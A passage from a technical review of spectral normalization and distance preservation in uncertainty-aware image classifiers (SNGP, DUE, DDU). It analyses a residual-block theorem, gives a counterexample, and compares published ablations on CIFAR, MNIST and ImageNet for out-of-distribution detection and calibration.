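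The remaining option is to keep every value. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* replaces 2 × 2 max pooling with a Haar wavelet transform, which turns four pixels into one scaled sum and three scaled differences. It replaces global average pooling with a cosine transform, whose first coefficient is proportional to the channel's average. With suitable scaling, both transforms preserve all distances, and a classifier can still use the averages. The network is invertible, but its scaled coupling blocks don't guarantee a lower constant. Replacing them with contractive residual blocks or additive coupling blocks would guarantee one from the pixels to the final layer. The output layer would then have to measure distances between vectors of at least 3,072 numbers, many of which may be irrelevant to the class.

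## Measurements of distance preservation in trained image networks

The residual-block theorem does not cover the image classifiers in SNGP, DUE and DDU, because these networks have far fewer features than pixel values. Smith and colleagues proposed that they might still keep ordinary images apart because downsampling discards only fine detail and residual blocks may preserve coarse differences. They tested this explanation on trained networks, then searched for images that the networks fail to separate.

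### Which details survive downsampling

An image is a sum of waves, in which slow waves carry coarse content such as large light and dark areas, and fast waves carry edges and texture. If a layer keeps only every second pixel of a row, the fastest possible wave, (1, −1, 1, −1, …), becomes (1, 1, …), the same as a row of constant brightness. A slow wave that repeats every eight pixels, (1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7, 0, 0.7), becomes (1, 0, −1, 0), which is still recognisably a wave.

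The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem implies that when a layer keeps only every second pixel, waves longer than four of the original pixels remain distinguishable. Shorter waves look like longer ones, which is called aliasing. Blurring the image before dropping pixels removes the shorter waves, so they cannot distort the longer ones.

A Wide ResNet halves the resolution twice, turning a 32 × 32 image into an 8 × 8 feature map. This map can represent only waves that repeat over more than eight input pixels, which Smith and colleagues define as the low-frequency band. Two images that differ within this band remain distinct after downsampling, unless the residual blocks have already cancelled the difference.

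### The low-frequency theorem

Most parts of a residual branch treat each frequency separately. Convolutions do, and the Fourier method for computing their singular values relies on this property. Batch normalization does too, since it rescales all frequencies in a channel equally.

ReLU mixes frequencies. It multiplies the image by a mask that is 1 where a value is positive and 0 elsewhere, which spreads the content of each frequency over many others. For example, it turns the row (1, −1, 1, −1) into (1, 0, 1, 0), which is a constant 0.5 plus the original wave at half its height. The constant is low-frequency content that the input lacked.

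The theorem of Smith and colleagues requires the low-frequency band to contain more of the difference between two images than any other band of the same width. They reason that spreading this difference across frequencies cannot increase the low band's share, so ReLU should shrink the coarse part. If the branch is contractive, the reverse triangle inequality then gives a lower bound on the coarse distance after the block, as it does for the full distance in the original theorem.

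Extending the result to a whole network requires low frequencies to dominate the difference in every intermediate feature map before downsampling, not just in the images. Smith and colleagues do not prove this and doubt anyone could without further assumptions or a change to the architecture.

### A counterexample for a single block

The theorem also fails for one block. A counterexample compares a row of four pixels, x = (3, 3, 3, −1), with a row of zeros. The low band contains only the constant wave, so the coarse part of a row is its average. The Fourier transform of the difference has magnitude 8 at the constant wave and 4 at each of the other three frequencies, so the low band dominates. But ReLU turns x into (3, 3, 3, 0), which raises the average from 2 to 2.25.

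A contractive branch can use this increase to cancel the coarse difference completely. With the branch g(x) = −(8/9)·ReLU(x), the block sends x to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1), whose average is 0, and leaves the row of zeros unchanged. The outputs still differ, as the original theorem requires, but their coarse parts are identical. The proof wrongly treats the contributions to each frequency as positive amounts that can only add up. They are complex numbers, so they can cancel, and a mask can remove a contribution that was cancelling others.

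A weaker statement does hold. Write v for the difference between two inputs and v_low for its coarse part. The branch changes the difference by at most α·|v|, so it changes the coarse part by at most that much too. The coarse distance after the block is therefore at least

|v_low| − α·|v|.

This is positive if |v_low|/|v| is greater than α. For α = 0.5, the coarse part must account for more than 25% of the squared length of the difference, and for α = 0.9, more than 81%. In the example it accounts for 57%, which is too little for α = 8/9.

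Using the average as the coarse part is realistic because global average pooling keeps only the average of each channel. The low-frequency account describes the 8 × 8 maps before pooling. After pooling, even a correct version of the theorem would protect only differences in the constant wave.

### The test on ordinary images

Smith and colleagues trained small Wide ResNets (depth 10, narrowest standard width) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, 25 times for each setting. To match their analysis, they used the modified shortcuts and batch normalization described earlier. They checked how often low frequencies dominated and how often a branch shrank the coarse part of the difference between two images.

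On FashionMNIST, low frequencies dominated for 86% of the inputs. The table gives the results at four successive points in the network, in percent.

| Norm bound c | Low frequencies dominate | Branch shrinks the coarse difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18, 24, 48, 47 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.95 | 18, 25, 48, 46 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 0.99 | 18, 25, 51, 48 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 3 | 24, 28, 53, 47 | 98, 100, 100, 100 |
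| 6 | 24, 28, 53, 47 | 95, 92, 100, 100 |
| 9 | 25, 28, 54, 47 | 100, 85, 100, 100 |
| None | 24, 25, 53, 47 | 100, 86, 100, 100 |

The branches shrank coarse differences far more often than the theorem's condition held, so the condition cannot be the main explanation for the shrinking. Smith and colleagues consider it a crude sufficient condition because it does not account for how the ReLU mask depends on the image.

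The perfect scores for norm bounds below 1 may be less informative than they look. Smith and colleagues describe the test in two ways. In one, the low-pass filter (which removes the fast waves) comes after the branch, and a contractive branch could fail. In the other, the filter comes before the branch. A contractive branch would always pass this second test, regardless of what ReLU does to the frequencies, because it shrinks the distance between any two inputs, including filtered images.

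Networks without spectral normalization also scored between 86% and 100%, about the same as those with c = 9. Ordinary training therefore produces much of the effect. With norm bounds above 1, violations were more common early in training and mostly disappeared later, which Smith and colleagues could not explain.

The other two datasets give quite different pictures of what normalization adds:

- **On MNIST**, the first branch passed for every pair when c was below 1, but for only 55% to 69% of cases when c was 3, 6 or 9, and 60% without normalization. These figures varied by 26 to 31 percentage points between training runs. The later branches passed in at least 96% of cases.
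- **On CIFAR-10**, a full Wide ResNet-28-10 passed in every case at all 13 points tested, with every norm bound and without any. Low frequencies dominated for 66% of the inputs and for between 17% and 95% of the feature maps.

A tight bound clearly matters for the first branch on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the closest of the three to the usual SNGP experiments, the test cannot show any benefit because the unconstrained network already has a perfect score.

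The test also gives each branch only a pass or a fail. A branch that shrinks the coarse difference by 1% passes, but if its output difference points in the opposite direction to the input difference, the block keeps only 1% of the coarse distance. Twelve such blocks would keep 10⁻²⁴ of it. Counting the branches that pass would not reveal this loss, but measuring the distance between two images at the start and end of the network would.

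### Searching for images that collapse

Smith and colleagues also looked for failures deliberately. Their search starts from an image x₀ with features y₀ and tries to move far away while keeping the features close to y₀:

1. Add a small perturbation to x₀ to get x. At x₀ itself, the distance to y₀ is zero and gives no usable gradient.
2. Choose a random direction v.
3. Compute the gradient g of the feature distance |f(x) − y₀| with respect to the pixels.
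4. Remove the part of v that lies along g, leaving a direction in which the feature distance stays constant to first order.
5. Take a small step in that direction, then repeat from step 2.

With two pixels, if v = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4), step 4 subtracts 0.12·g from v and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to g. Each step needs only one gradient, not the whole Jacobian. Because the steps have a finite length, the features gradually drift away from y₀.

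The search can also use only coarse or only fine changes. Smith and colleagues plot its progress for 1,000 images and report the distances moved on CIFAR-10. In each case the image moved about 4.47 units, equivalent to a change of 0.08 in each of the 3,072 input values. The table shows how far the features moved.

| Norm bound c | Any change | Fine changes only | Coarse changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
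| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

At c = 0.9, the features moved 0.20 units per unit of image distance, compared with 0.15 without normalization. The tight bound thus made collapse somewhat harder to find, while c = 9 gave no improvement. But these are raw feature distances, so a network whose features are all 1.3 times as large as another's would show the same advantage without separating images any better relative to its own scale. Dividing by the typical feature distance between two ordinary images would have made the comparison fairer.

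Coarse changes moved the features less than fine changes did in every row, whereas the low-frequency account predicts the opposite. Smith and colleagues conclude that the search finds images for which low frequencies stop dominating somewhere inside the network.

To check this explanation, Smith and colleagues inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block. The search then found no coarse changes that left the features nearly unchanged, though it still found fine ones. This agrees with the weaker bound above. If a difference is entirely coarse, |v_low| equals |v|, and a contractive block followed by a filter keeps at least 1 − α of it. The filters greatly reduced accuracy, though they do not report by how much, so the design is not practical beyond this test.

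The search is also fairly weak. Independent random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 100 steps of length 0.1 move an image only about 1 unit, whereas steps in a consistent direction would move it up to 10. A search that chose its directions would probably find worse cases. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes one that moves an image towards a chosen target. At each step it takes the difference between the target and the current image, removes the part along the gradient of the model's confidence, and adds a small correction to keep the confidence high. Because it constrains confidence and not features, it can find distant images with equal confidence whose features are still far apart.

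### From tested pairs to all inputs

A single pair of inputs gives only an upper bound on the lower constant L1, equal to the pair's ratio of feature distance to input distance. The search shows that L1 is at most about 0.20 for the network with c = 0.9. The dimension theorem proves that L1 is zero if the features have fewer dimensions than the image.

Tests on ordinary images can give good evidence of how often a network violates a distance-preservation condition on other ordinary images. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can form 5,000 separate pairs. If none of these pairs violated the condition, the violation rate would be below 0.06% with 95% confidence, but only for pairs drawn in the same way. This would be little evidence about house numbers, random noise or images from a broken camera, which are the inputs that uncertainty estimates are needed to detect.

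On CIFAR-10, every sampled pair passed the check on each branch, but the search found changes to images that altered their features relatively little in the same kind of network.

### Later measurements

The most direct measurement of distance preservation would be the spread of the ratio |f(x) − f(y)|/|x − y| for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or the singular values of the network's Jacobian. Later studies have measured related quantities, but mostly in other kinds of network or without comparing different norm bounds.

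Wizgall and colleagues come closest to measuring distance preservation, but in residual networks for tabular data. They took 20,000 random pairs of inputs, kept the closest quarter, and calculated the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances. A correlation of 1 means the network keeps the pairs in the same order of distance. Spectral normalization raised the correlation by 0.21 on average, and by at least 0.15 for each of eight uncertainty methods. Strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, raised it by only 0.01, so the effect does not come from regularization in general.

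Without normalization, deeper networks preserved distances less well, and normalization generally helped deeper networks more. The tuning procedure chose the depth, so other differences between the networks may contribute to this pattern. The result is still notable because the residual-block theorem does not apply to these networks, which have a ReLU after each addition and norm bounds ranging from 0.5 to 3. But a rank correlation ignores scale, so a network that divided every distance by a million would score a perfect 1.

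Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization. At each layer they measured the share of the variation in the features that lies within classes, which is zero when all images in a class have identical features. They treat a share below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. With normalization, the share stayed above this threshold until the final layer, but it fell below it earlier without normalization.

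This suggests that normalization keeps more of the differences between images of the same class. However, the measure is only a proxy for feature collapse, because it averages over familiar images and can be high even if the network gives a house number exactly the same features as a cat. Some intermediate layers of the unconstrained network also separated the classes well without collapsing. At one of them, assigning each image to the nearest class average gave 95% accuracy, with a within-class share of 0.28. Using features from such a layer may be an alternative to normalizing the whole network.

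*Residual Alignment* (2024) measures the singular values of each branch's Jacobian in trained residual networks. If the largest singular value stays below 1 along the whole line between two inputs, the branch cannot cancel the difference between them. In a 34-layer network, the largest singular value scaled inversely with depth, roughly in the last blocks. Training can therefore make late branches less sensitive without an explicit norm bound, but the study did not compare normalized and unnormalized networks.

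Skip connections may account for much of the protection against feature collapse. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found in toy examples that combining skip connections with a Lipschitz constraint reduced collapse, and they attribute most of the reduction to the skip connections. This fits the high scores of the unnormalized networks tested by Smith and colleagues, which also had skip connections. Charpentier and colleagues also found that training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse, as some features irrelevant to the labels still disappeared completely.

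## Experiments with and without the constraint: toy problems and image classifiers

SNGP, DUE and DDU all combine a constrained feature extractor with an uncertainty score that an ordinary classifier lacks. When one of them detects unfamiliar inputs better than a softmax network, either part could be responsible. The cleanest way to find out is to train the same network with both parts, with neither, and with each part alone. Liu and colleagues did this for SNGP. Most other studies changed several things at once, so the source of their gains is less clear.

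### Two moons and two ovals

Liu and colleagues began with two classification problems in the plane. In two moons, the classes are interlocking crescents, and in two ovals, they are flattened clouds of points that a straight line can separate. Each class has 500 training points, and a cluster of OOD points lies away from both classes. A dense layer maps the two coordinates to 128 numbers, which then pass through 12 residual layers of the same width. Liu and colleagues used an exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates as the standard of comparison, because distance in the plane is a sensible measure of unfamiliarity.

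The results are maps of the plane coloured by uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the model's confidence in its prediction. This is 1 at 50% confidence and 0.04 at 99%. The exact Gaussian process had low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty elsewhere. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, so it was confident about the OOD cluster. Adding a Gaussian process layer to an unconstrained network helped only partly, since the uncertainty still depended strongly on the distance from the boundary. With spectral normalization as well, the map looked much like that of the exact Gaussian process.

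Spectral normalization without the Gaussian process layer was tested only in a smaller two-moons experiment, using a six-layer network. That network remained confident far from the data. Both parts therefore seem necessary for two-dimensional data, as the theory predicts.

This evidence consists of pictures, without detection scores. For the six-layer networks, Liu and colleagues also visualized the features with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. Because t-SNE does not preserve larger distances, these plots are weak evidence about whether the network preserves them.

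The papers on DUE and DDU include their own two-moons tests with four-layer networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared DUE with a similar Gaussian process model on a plain feed-forward network, and Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with a plain network of the same size. In both tests, only the plain network was confident far from the data. The plain networks lacked both skip connections and spectral normalization, so neither test shows which of the two made the difference. The theorem's guarantee also explains little of DUE's success, because with DUE's norm bound of 0.95, the guaranteed lower constant for four residual blocks is only 0.05⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

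### Why the plane cannot stand in for images

A network that goes from 2 dimensions to 128 need not lose information. Even a dense layer with random weights nearly preserves distances, apart from a common scale. If the weights are independent with variance 1, the layer's two singular values are typically between √128 − √2 ≈ 9.9 and √128 + √2 ≈ 12.7, so their ratio is at most about 1.3. The later layers all have the same width and identity shortcuts, so the residual-block theorem would cover all of them if the norm bound were below 1. SNGP's image network goes from 3,072 dimensions to 640, through strided shortcuts and pooling, and the theorem covers none of its blocks.

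The unconstrained network also has much less information to lose when the inputs are two-dimensional. It can discard at most one direction and still separate the classes, and its 128 coordinates leave plenty of room to keep that direction. An image classifier can discard many more, because images have thousands of directions and most of them don't help predict the labels.

A more basic difference is that the OOD cluster in two moons is unfamiliar because it is far from the training data, whereas pixel distance can be misleading for images. Suppose each photograph in a collection has 3,072 pixel values, and each value varies around the same mid-grey with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two unrelated photographs are then typically √3,072 × 0.25 × √2 ≈ 19.6 apart, but a plain grey square is only about 13.9 from each of them. An extractor that preserved pixel distances perfectly would place the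 grey square closer to the training photographs than a new photograph would be, and a Gaussian process would tend to be more confident about the square. The toy problems show that the mechanism can work when input distance is informative, but they are little evidence that it works on images.

### Four versions of one image classifier

Liu and colleagues trained each of the four versions of a Wide ResNet-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Their uncertainty score was the maximum softmax probability, which in SNGP also reflects the variance from the Gaussian process. The table gives AUROCs for a distant OOD dataset, SVHN, and for the other CIFAR dataset, whose images look much more like the training data.

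| Network | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| Normalization only | 0.945 | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.835 | 0.797 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process layer. On its own it raised the AUROC against SVHN by 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.036 for CIFAR-100. Normalization on its own made no difference, but that is a poor test of the constraint, because an ordinary output layer makes no use of distances from the training data. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where normalization lowered the AUROC against SVHN by 0.004 for CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.011 for CIFAR-100. (A gradient penalty in place of normalization did worse, with 0.939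 on CIFAR-10.)

The gain on CIFAR-100 could easily be due to chance. The scores of both versions have spreads of about 0.02. If these are standard deviations across the ten runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, nearly as large as the 0.011 gain. Detecting a true gain of that size reliably would take about 50 runs of each version. By the same calculation, the gains from the Gaussian process layer are about seven standard errors on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100.

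Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in combination with three other techniques: Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and AugMix, which trains the network on randomly distorted copies of its images. These are the AUROCs against SVHN:

| Combined with | CIFAR-10: Gaussian process only | CIFAR-10: both | CIFAR-100: Gaussian process only | CIFAR-100: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
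| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| AugMix | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.870 |

Normalization lowered the score slightly in every row for CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.010 to 0.015 in every row for CIFAR-100. The four rows are weaker evidence than four independent experiments because the first three may share networks, since dropout at test time and ensembling only change how trained networks make predictions. AugMix requires new training, and its row shows the same pattern. A small benefit on CIFAR-100 is therefore plausible, but there is no sign of one on CIFAR-10.

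Liu and colleagues argue that augmentation teaches the network better distances, so normalization adds less, and that the gap between the last two versions is smaller with AugMix. The gap is smaller for calibration error on CIFAR-100, which normalization reduced from 0.034 to 0.030 without AugMix and left at 0.042 with it. But for detecting SVHN from CIFAR-100, normalization helped more with AugMix than without it.

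These experiments did not test a tight constraint. The norm bound was 6, which may rarely have required rescaling, and batch normalization can undo much of the rescaling that did occur. The small differences show that this form of spectral normalization changes little on these datasets, but they don't show what a properly contractive network would do. The choice of score had a larger effect than the choice of extractor. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.984 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a Dempster–Shafer score, which is computed from the class scores in a different way.

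### Calibration on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues trained the four versions of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs. They measured calibration error on clean and artificially corrupted test images, again averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
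| Plain | 76.2% | 0.032 | 0.103 |
| Normalization only | 76.4% | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process only | 76.0% | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Both (SNGP) | 76.1% | 0.013 | 0.045 |

With an ordinary output layer, normalization more than doubled the calibration error on clean images but reduced it on corrupted ones. With the Gaussian process layer, normalization reduced the error by 0.004 on both. The reduction on clean images is probably real, since the spread is only 0.001 with or without normalization. The reduction on corrupted images may be noise, since SNGP's spread there is 0.012, three times the difference.

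Even the larger gain from the Gaussian process layer may well be unrelated to distance. Liu and colleagues fit the kernel's overall amplitude on held-out data, and they note that this works much like temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the class scores by one number chosen on held-out data. The Gaussian process versions therefore include a calibration step that a plain softmax network normally lacks. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a plain Wide ResNet, its calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0085, compared with the 0.018 they measured for SNGP. On CIFAR-100 the two were close, at 0.046 for the plain network and 0.043 for SNGP.

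### DUE's rise from 0.498 to 0.959

The most dramatic figures in favour of the constraint come from van Amersfoort and colleagues. They took two earlier methods for training a Gaussian process on top of a network, SV-DKL and GPDNN, and combined each with two feature extractors. GPDNN with the constrained extractor is essentially DUE. The models trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data:

| Method | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, constrained | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, constrained |
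|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 | 93.7% | 95.6% |

Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that constraints on the extractor are crucial. But the unconstrained extractor was VGG-19, an older design without skip connections, and the constrained one was a Wide ResNet with spectral normalization. The columns therefore differ in architecture, skip connections and normalization, and the two-point accuracy gap shows that the Wide ResNet was also the better classifier.

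Other results suggest that the architecture could explain much of the gain. Using plain softmax scores and no normalization, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.858 for the similar VGG-16 and 0.944 for a Wide ResNet on the same pair of datasets. That difference is slightly larger than GPDNN's whole gain of 0.082. In the DUE paper, a plain softmax Wide ResNet scored 0.932, so the constrained models' advantage over it is about 0.026, and part of that must come from the Gaussian process.

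SV-DKL's AUROC of 0.498 is no better than guessing. Architecture alone can't explain it, because GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same kind of unconstrained extractor. Something about SV-DKL must also have contributed. Its training may have collapsed the features more completely, which would be consistent with the same paper's analysis of the training objective. Alternatively, its output layer may have given almost every image the same uncertainty. That would also produce an AUROC very close to 0.5 in every run, which would match the reported spread of only 0.001. A Wide ResNet without normalization would have been the natural control. The closest available substitute, the version of SNGP with only the Gaussian process, scored 0.964.

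### DDU with and without normalization

DDU fits its density model after training, so the same network can provide both a softmax score and a feature density, which makes comparing the scores cleaner. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 and a VGG-16, each with and without spectral normalization, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives AUROCs for feature density. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

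| Training data and OOD data | Wide ResNet, without | Wide ResNet, with | VGG-16, without | VGG-16, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.961 | 0.979 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.741 |

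Normalization improved the Wide ResNet on four of the five tests. The largest gain, 0.050 on the last test, far exceeds the variation between runs. In VGG-16, normalization changed the score by less than 0.004 in either direction. The residual-block argument predicts this difference, since VGG-16 has no skip connections. The comparison is the best evidence from these experiments that the constraint works for the intended reason, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

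The gap between the two architectures is usually larger than the effect of normalization. From this, Mukhoti and colleagues infer that the sensitivity provided by skip connections matters more than the smoothness provided by normalization. However, a better network can improve any score. If skip connections helped mainly by preserving distances, the gap between the architectures should be larger for feature density than for softmax entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Without normalization, this was true in only one of the five tests, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the gap was 0.119 for density and 0.007 for softmax entropy. In the other four tests, the gap was larger for softmax entropy.

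Two other comparisons fit the distance explanation better. One uses Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificially ambiguous digits to MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the OOD data. Softmax entropy gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84 for all three networks tested, while feature density gave 0.714 for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 0.890 for VGG-16 and 0.999 for a normalized 18-layer residual network. The other, from the published version of the paper, uses networks trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as the OOD data. ImageNet-O contains photographs from other classes, chosen because a standard network classifies them confidently. Mukhoti and colleagues found that density raised the AUROC from 0.514 to 0.713 for a 50-layer residual network but only from 0.507 to 0.543 for VGG-16, although the two networks' accuracies were within 2.3 points of each other. The residual networks in both tests had normalization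 as well as skip connections, so the results support the combination but do not show which part matters.

To make the network more sensitive, DDU also uses average pooling in the shortcuts that reduce resolution, so that every pixel contributes, and replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU. The ablation does not vary these changes separately. If only the normalized networks had them, they could account for some of the improvement.

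### Removing the skip connections

Charpentier and colleagues studied skip connections by removing them from an otherwise unchanged architecture, a more direct test than comparing VGG with a Wide ResNet. They compared a network with neither skip connections nor spectral normalization, one with only skip connections, and one with both. They also applied spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers. They combined each network with DUE and with NatPN (Natural Posterior Network), a model that estimates uncertainty from the density of the features. They used an 18-layer residual network for MNIST and CIFAR, and a Wide ResNet for Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. The results are averages over five runs.

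The finding that skip connections do most to prevent feature collapse comes from a toy problem with two clusters of points at the same height, so the vertical coordinate does not help distinguish the classes. Networks without skip connections tended to discard this coordinate, and adding skip connections largely prevented this. With a loose norm bound, normalized networks behaved much like networks with only skip connections.

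On real images, the fully constrained version detected OOD inputs better on some of the simpler tasks, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not significantly better on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. Even for a single training set, the benefit varied between OOD datasets. The constraint also made the networks less accurate on shifted data, where the classes are the same but the images look different, for example because of blur or a change in colour.

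Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network trained on greyscale digits and tested on coloured ones. They colour the digits by setting one of the three colour channels to zero, which turns a white digit yellow, magenta or cyan. Colour doesn't change which digit is shown, so a good classifier should ignore it. A network that has to respond to every change in its input passes the colour on to its features, and its accuracy falls. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that such irrelevant features can introduce spurious correlations, but the training digits have no colour, so the network can't have learned a correlation between colour and label. A simpler explanation is that colour moves the features in a direction that never varied in training, so the output layer has not learned to ignore it.

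The same study also uses the coloured digits as OOD data, so a model scores well on detection if it treats them as unfamiliar and on accuracy if it classifies them correctly despite the colour. A model can in principle do both, by giving a yellow 7 the right label but with high uncertainty. This requires features that change with the colour and an output layer that ignores the colour when choosing the class, which the output layer cannot learn from greyscale training data.

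These experiments do not test the theorem either. The norm bounds were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, and the standard 18-layer design applies a ReLU after each addition, which rules out a positive lower constant. Removing skip connections can also make a network harder to train, so some of the damage may be unrelated to distances. Still, only these image experiments vary skip connections without switching to a different architecture.

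Pre-training had a larger effect on CIFAR-100 results than the constraint did. For DUE with a 50-layer network, Charpentier and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average AUROC over five OOD datasets from 0.817 to 0.902 and accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4%. However, the AUROC for photographs of celebrities fell from 0.746 to 0.722.

### Where the results agree and conflict

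Several groups have trained both SNGP and a plain softmax network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, using a Wide ResNet each time. Their AUROCs give an idea of how much depends on details of training and scoring:

| Study | Runs | Plain softmax | SNGP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 0.946 | 0.960 | +0.014 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | 5 | 0.932 | 0.940 | +0.008 |
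| Mukhoti and colleagues | 25 | 0.944 | 0.940 | −0.004 |

SNGP scored 0.020 lower in the two later studies than in the original study. This gap is several times the 0.004 change from normalization in the original ablation, so comparing a constrained model from one paper with an unconstrained model from another provides almost no information about the constraint's effect.

Across the experiments, normalization has a modest effect on CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUROC against SVHN by 0.002 to 0.007 with SNGP's Gaussian process and raised it by 0.018 with DDU's feature density. The methods' different uncertainty scores may explain this. DDU measures density directly in the feature space, while SNGP's maximum probability still depends heavily on the gaps between class scores, so it may not reflect an improvement in the distances.

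The results for CIFAR-100 are harder to reconcile. In the SNGP ablation, normalizing a plain softmax network left its AUROC against SVHN almost unchanged, at 0.799 without normalization and 0.798 with it. In the DDU ablation, the same change to the same architecture raised the AUROC from 0.774 to 0.854 and accuracy by 0.7 points. DDU's altered shortcuts and activation functions might explain the difference, as might the norm bound. Normalization did not improve DDU's feature density score on this pair, although that score should benefit most from better distances.

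Spectral normalization also affects the two scores differently in a network without skip connections. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied it to VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.858 to 0.875 with softmax entropy but barely changed with feature density. Normalization does not guarantee a lower Lipschitz bound in such a network, so the improvement more likely comes from smoothness than from protection against feature collapse.

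## Costs in accuracy, training stability and computing time

SNGP and DUE classify images almost as accurately as ordinary networks, but their norm bounds are too loose for the residual-block theorem to apply. Bounds tight enough to guarantee useful distances reduce accuracy more.

### Why a tight bound costs accuracy

A good classifier magnifies the differences that determine the label and reduces the others. According to Liu and colleagues, minimising the loss in ordinary training pushes the class scores to large values, often by stretching feature space along a few directions relevant to the task. Contractive residual branches limit how much each block can magnify some differences relative to others. If the branch has Lipschitz constant α, the block can change the ratio between two differences by a factor of at most (1 + α)/(1 − α).

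Suppose two photographs of cats are 10 units apart, mostly because of their backgrounds, while the details that distinguish a cat from a dog account for 0.5 units. To make the two differences equally large, the network has to change their ratio by a factor of 20. This takes at least 15 blocks at α = 0.1, three at α = 0.5 and two at α = 0.9. As α approaches 0, each block approaches the identity map, and the network can do little more than its first and last layers could alone.

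A linear output layer can partly compensate by giving a small difference a large weight. A Gaussian process with the usual kernel can't, because it depends on the total distance between feature vectors, to which the background contributes as much as anything else. The same constraint may therefore reduce accuracy more in a distance-aware classifier than in a softmax one.

### How researchers choose the norm bound

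Liu and colleagues recommend trying bounds of c = 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest that preserves the original network's accuracy. They find values between 0.95 and 1 sufficient for dense layers but use 6 for a Wide ResNet. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the same rule to set DUE's bound to 3. Postels and colleagues instead chose the value with the lowest validation loss.

| Study | Model | Network | Training data | Chosen c |
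|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SNGP | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 6 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | DUE | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 3 |
| Postels and colleagues | SNGP, DDU | Three dense hidden layers | MNIST | 6 |
| Postels and colleagues | SNGP, DDU | 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 7 |
| Postels and colleagues | DUE | 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
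| Postels and colleagues | SNGP | 50-layer residual network | Street scenes | 6 |

All these values are well above 1, so none of them guarantees a contractive branch. The chosen value also varies for the same model and data, from 3 to 9 for DUE on CIFAR-10. Even for dense layers, where Liu and colleagues recommend values just below 1, Postels and colleagues got the lowest validation loss at 6.

The rule selects bounds that lose little accuracy, so the published accuracies don't show how much a tight bound would lose. Suppose a network scores 96.0% at c = 6, 95.9% at c = 3 and 93.0% at c = 0.9. The rule might select c = 3, and the reported loss would be 0.1 points, although a bound below 1 would reduce accuracy by 3 points. Neither rule takes uncertainty into account, understandably, because developers rarely know in advance what unfamiliar inputs a model will receive.

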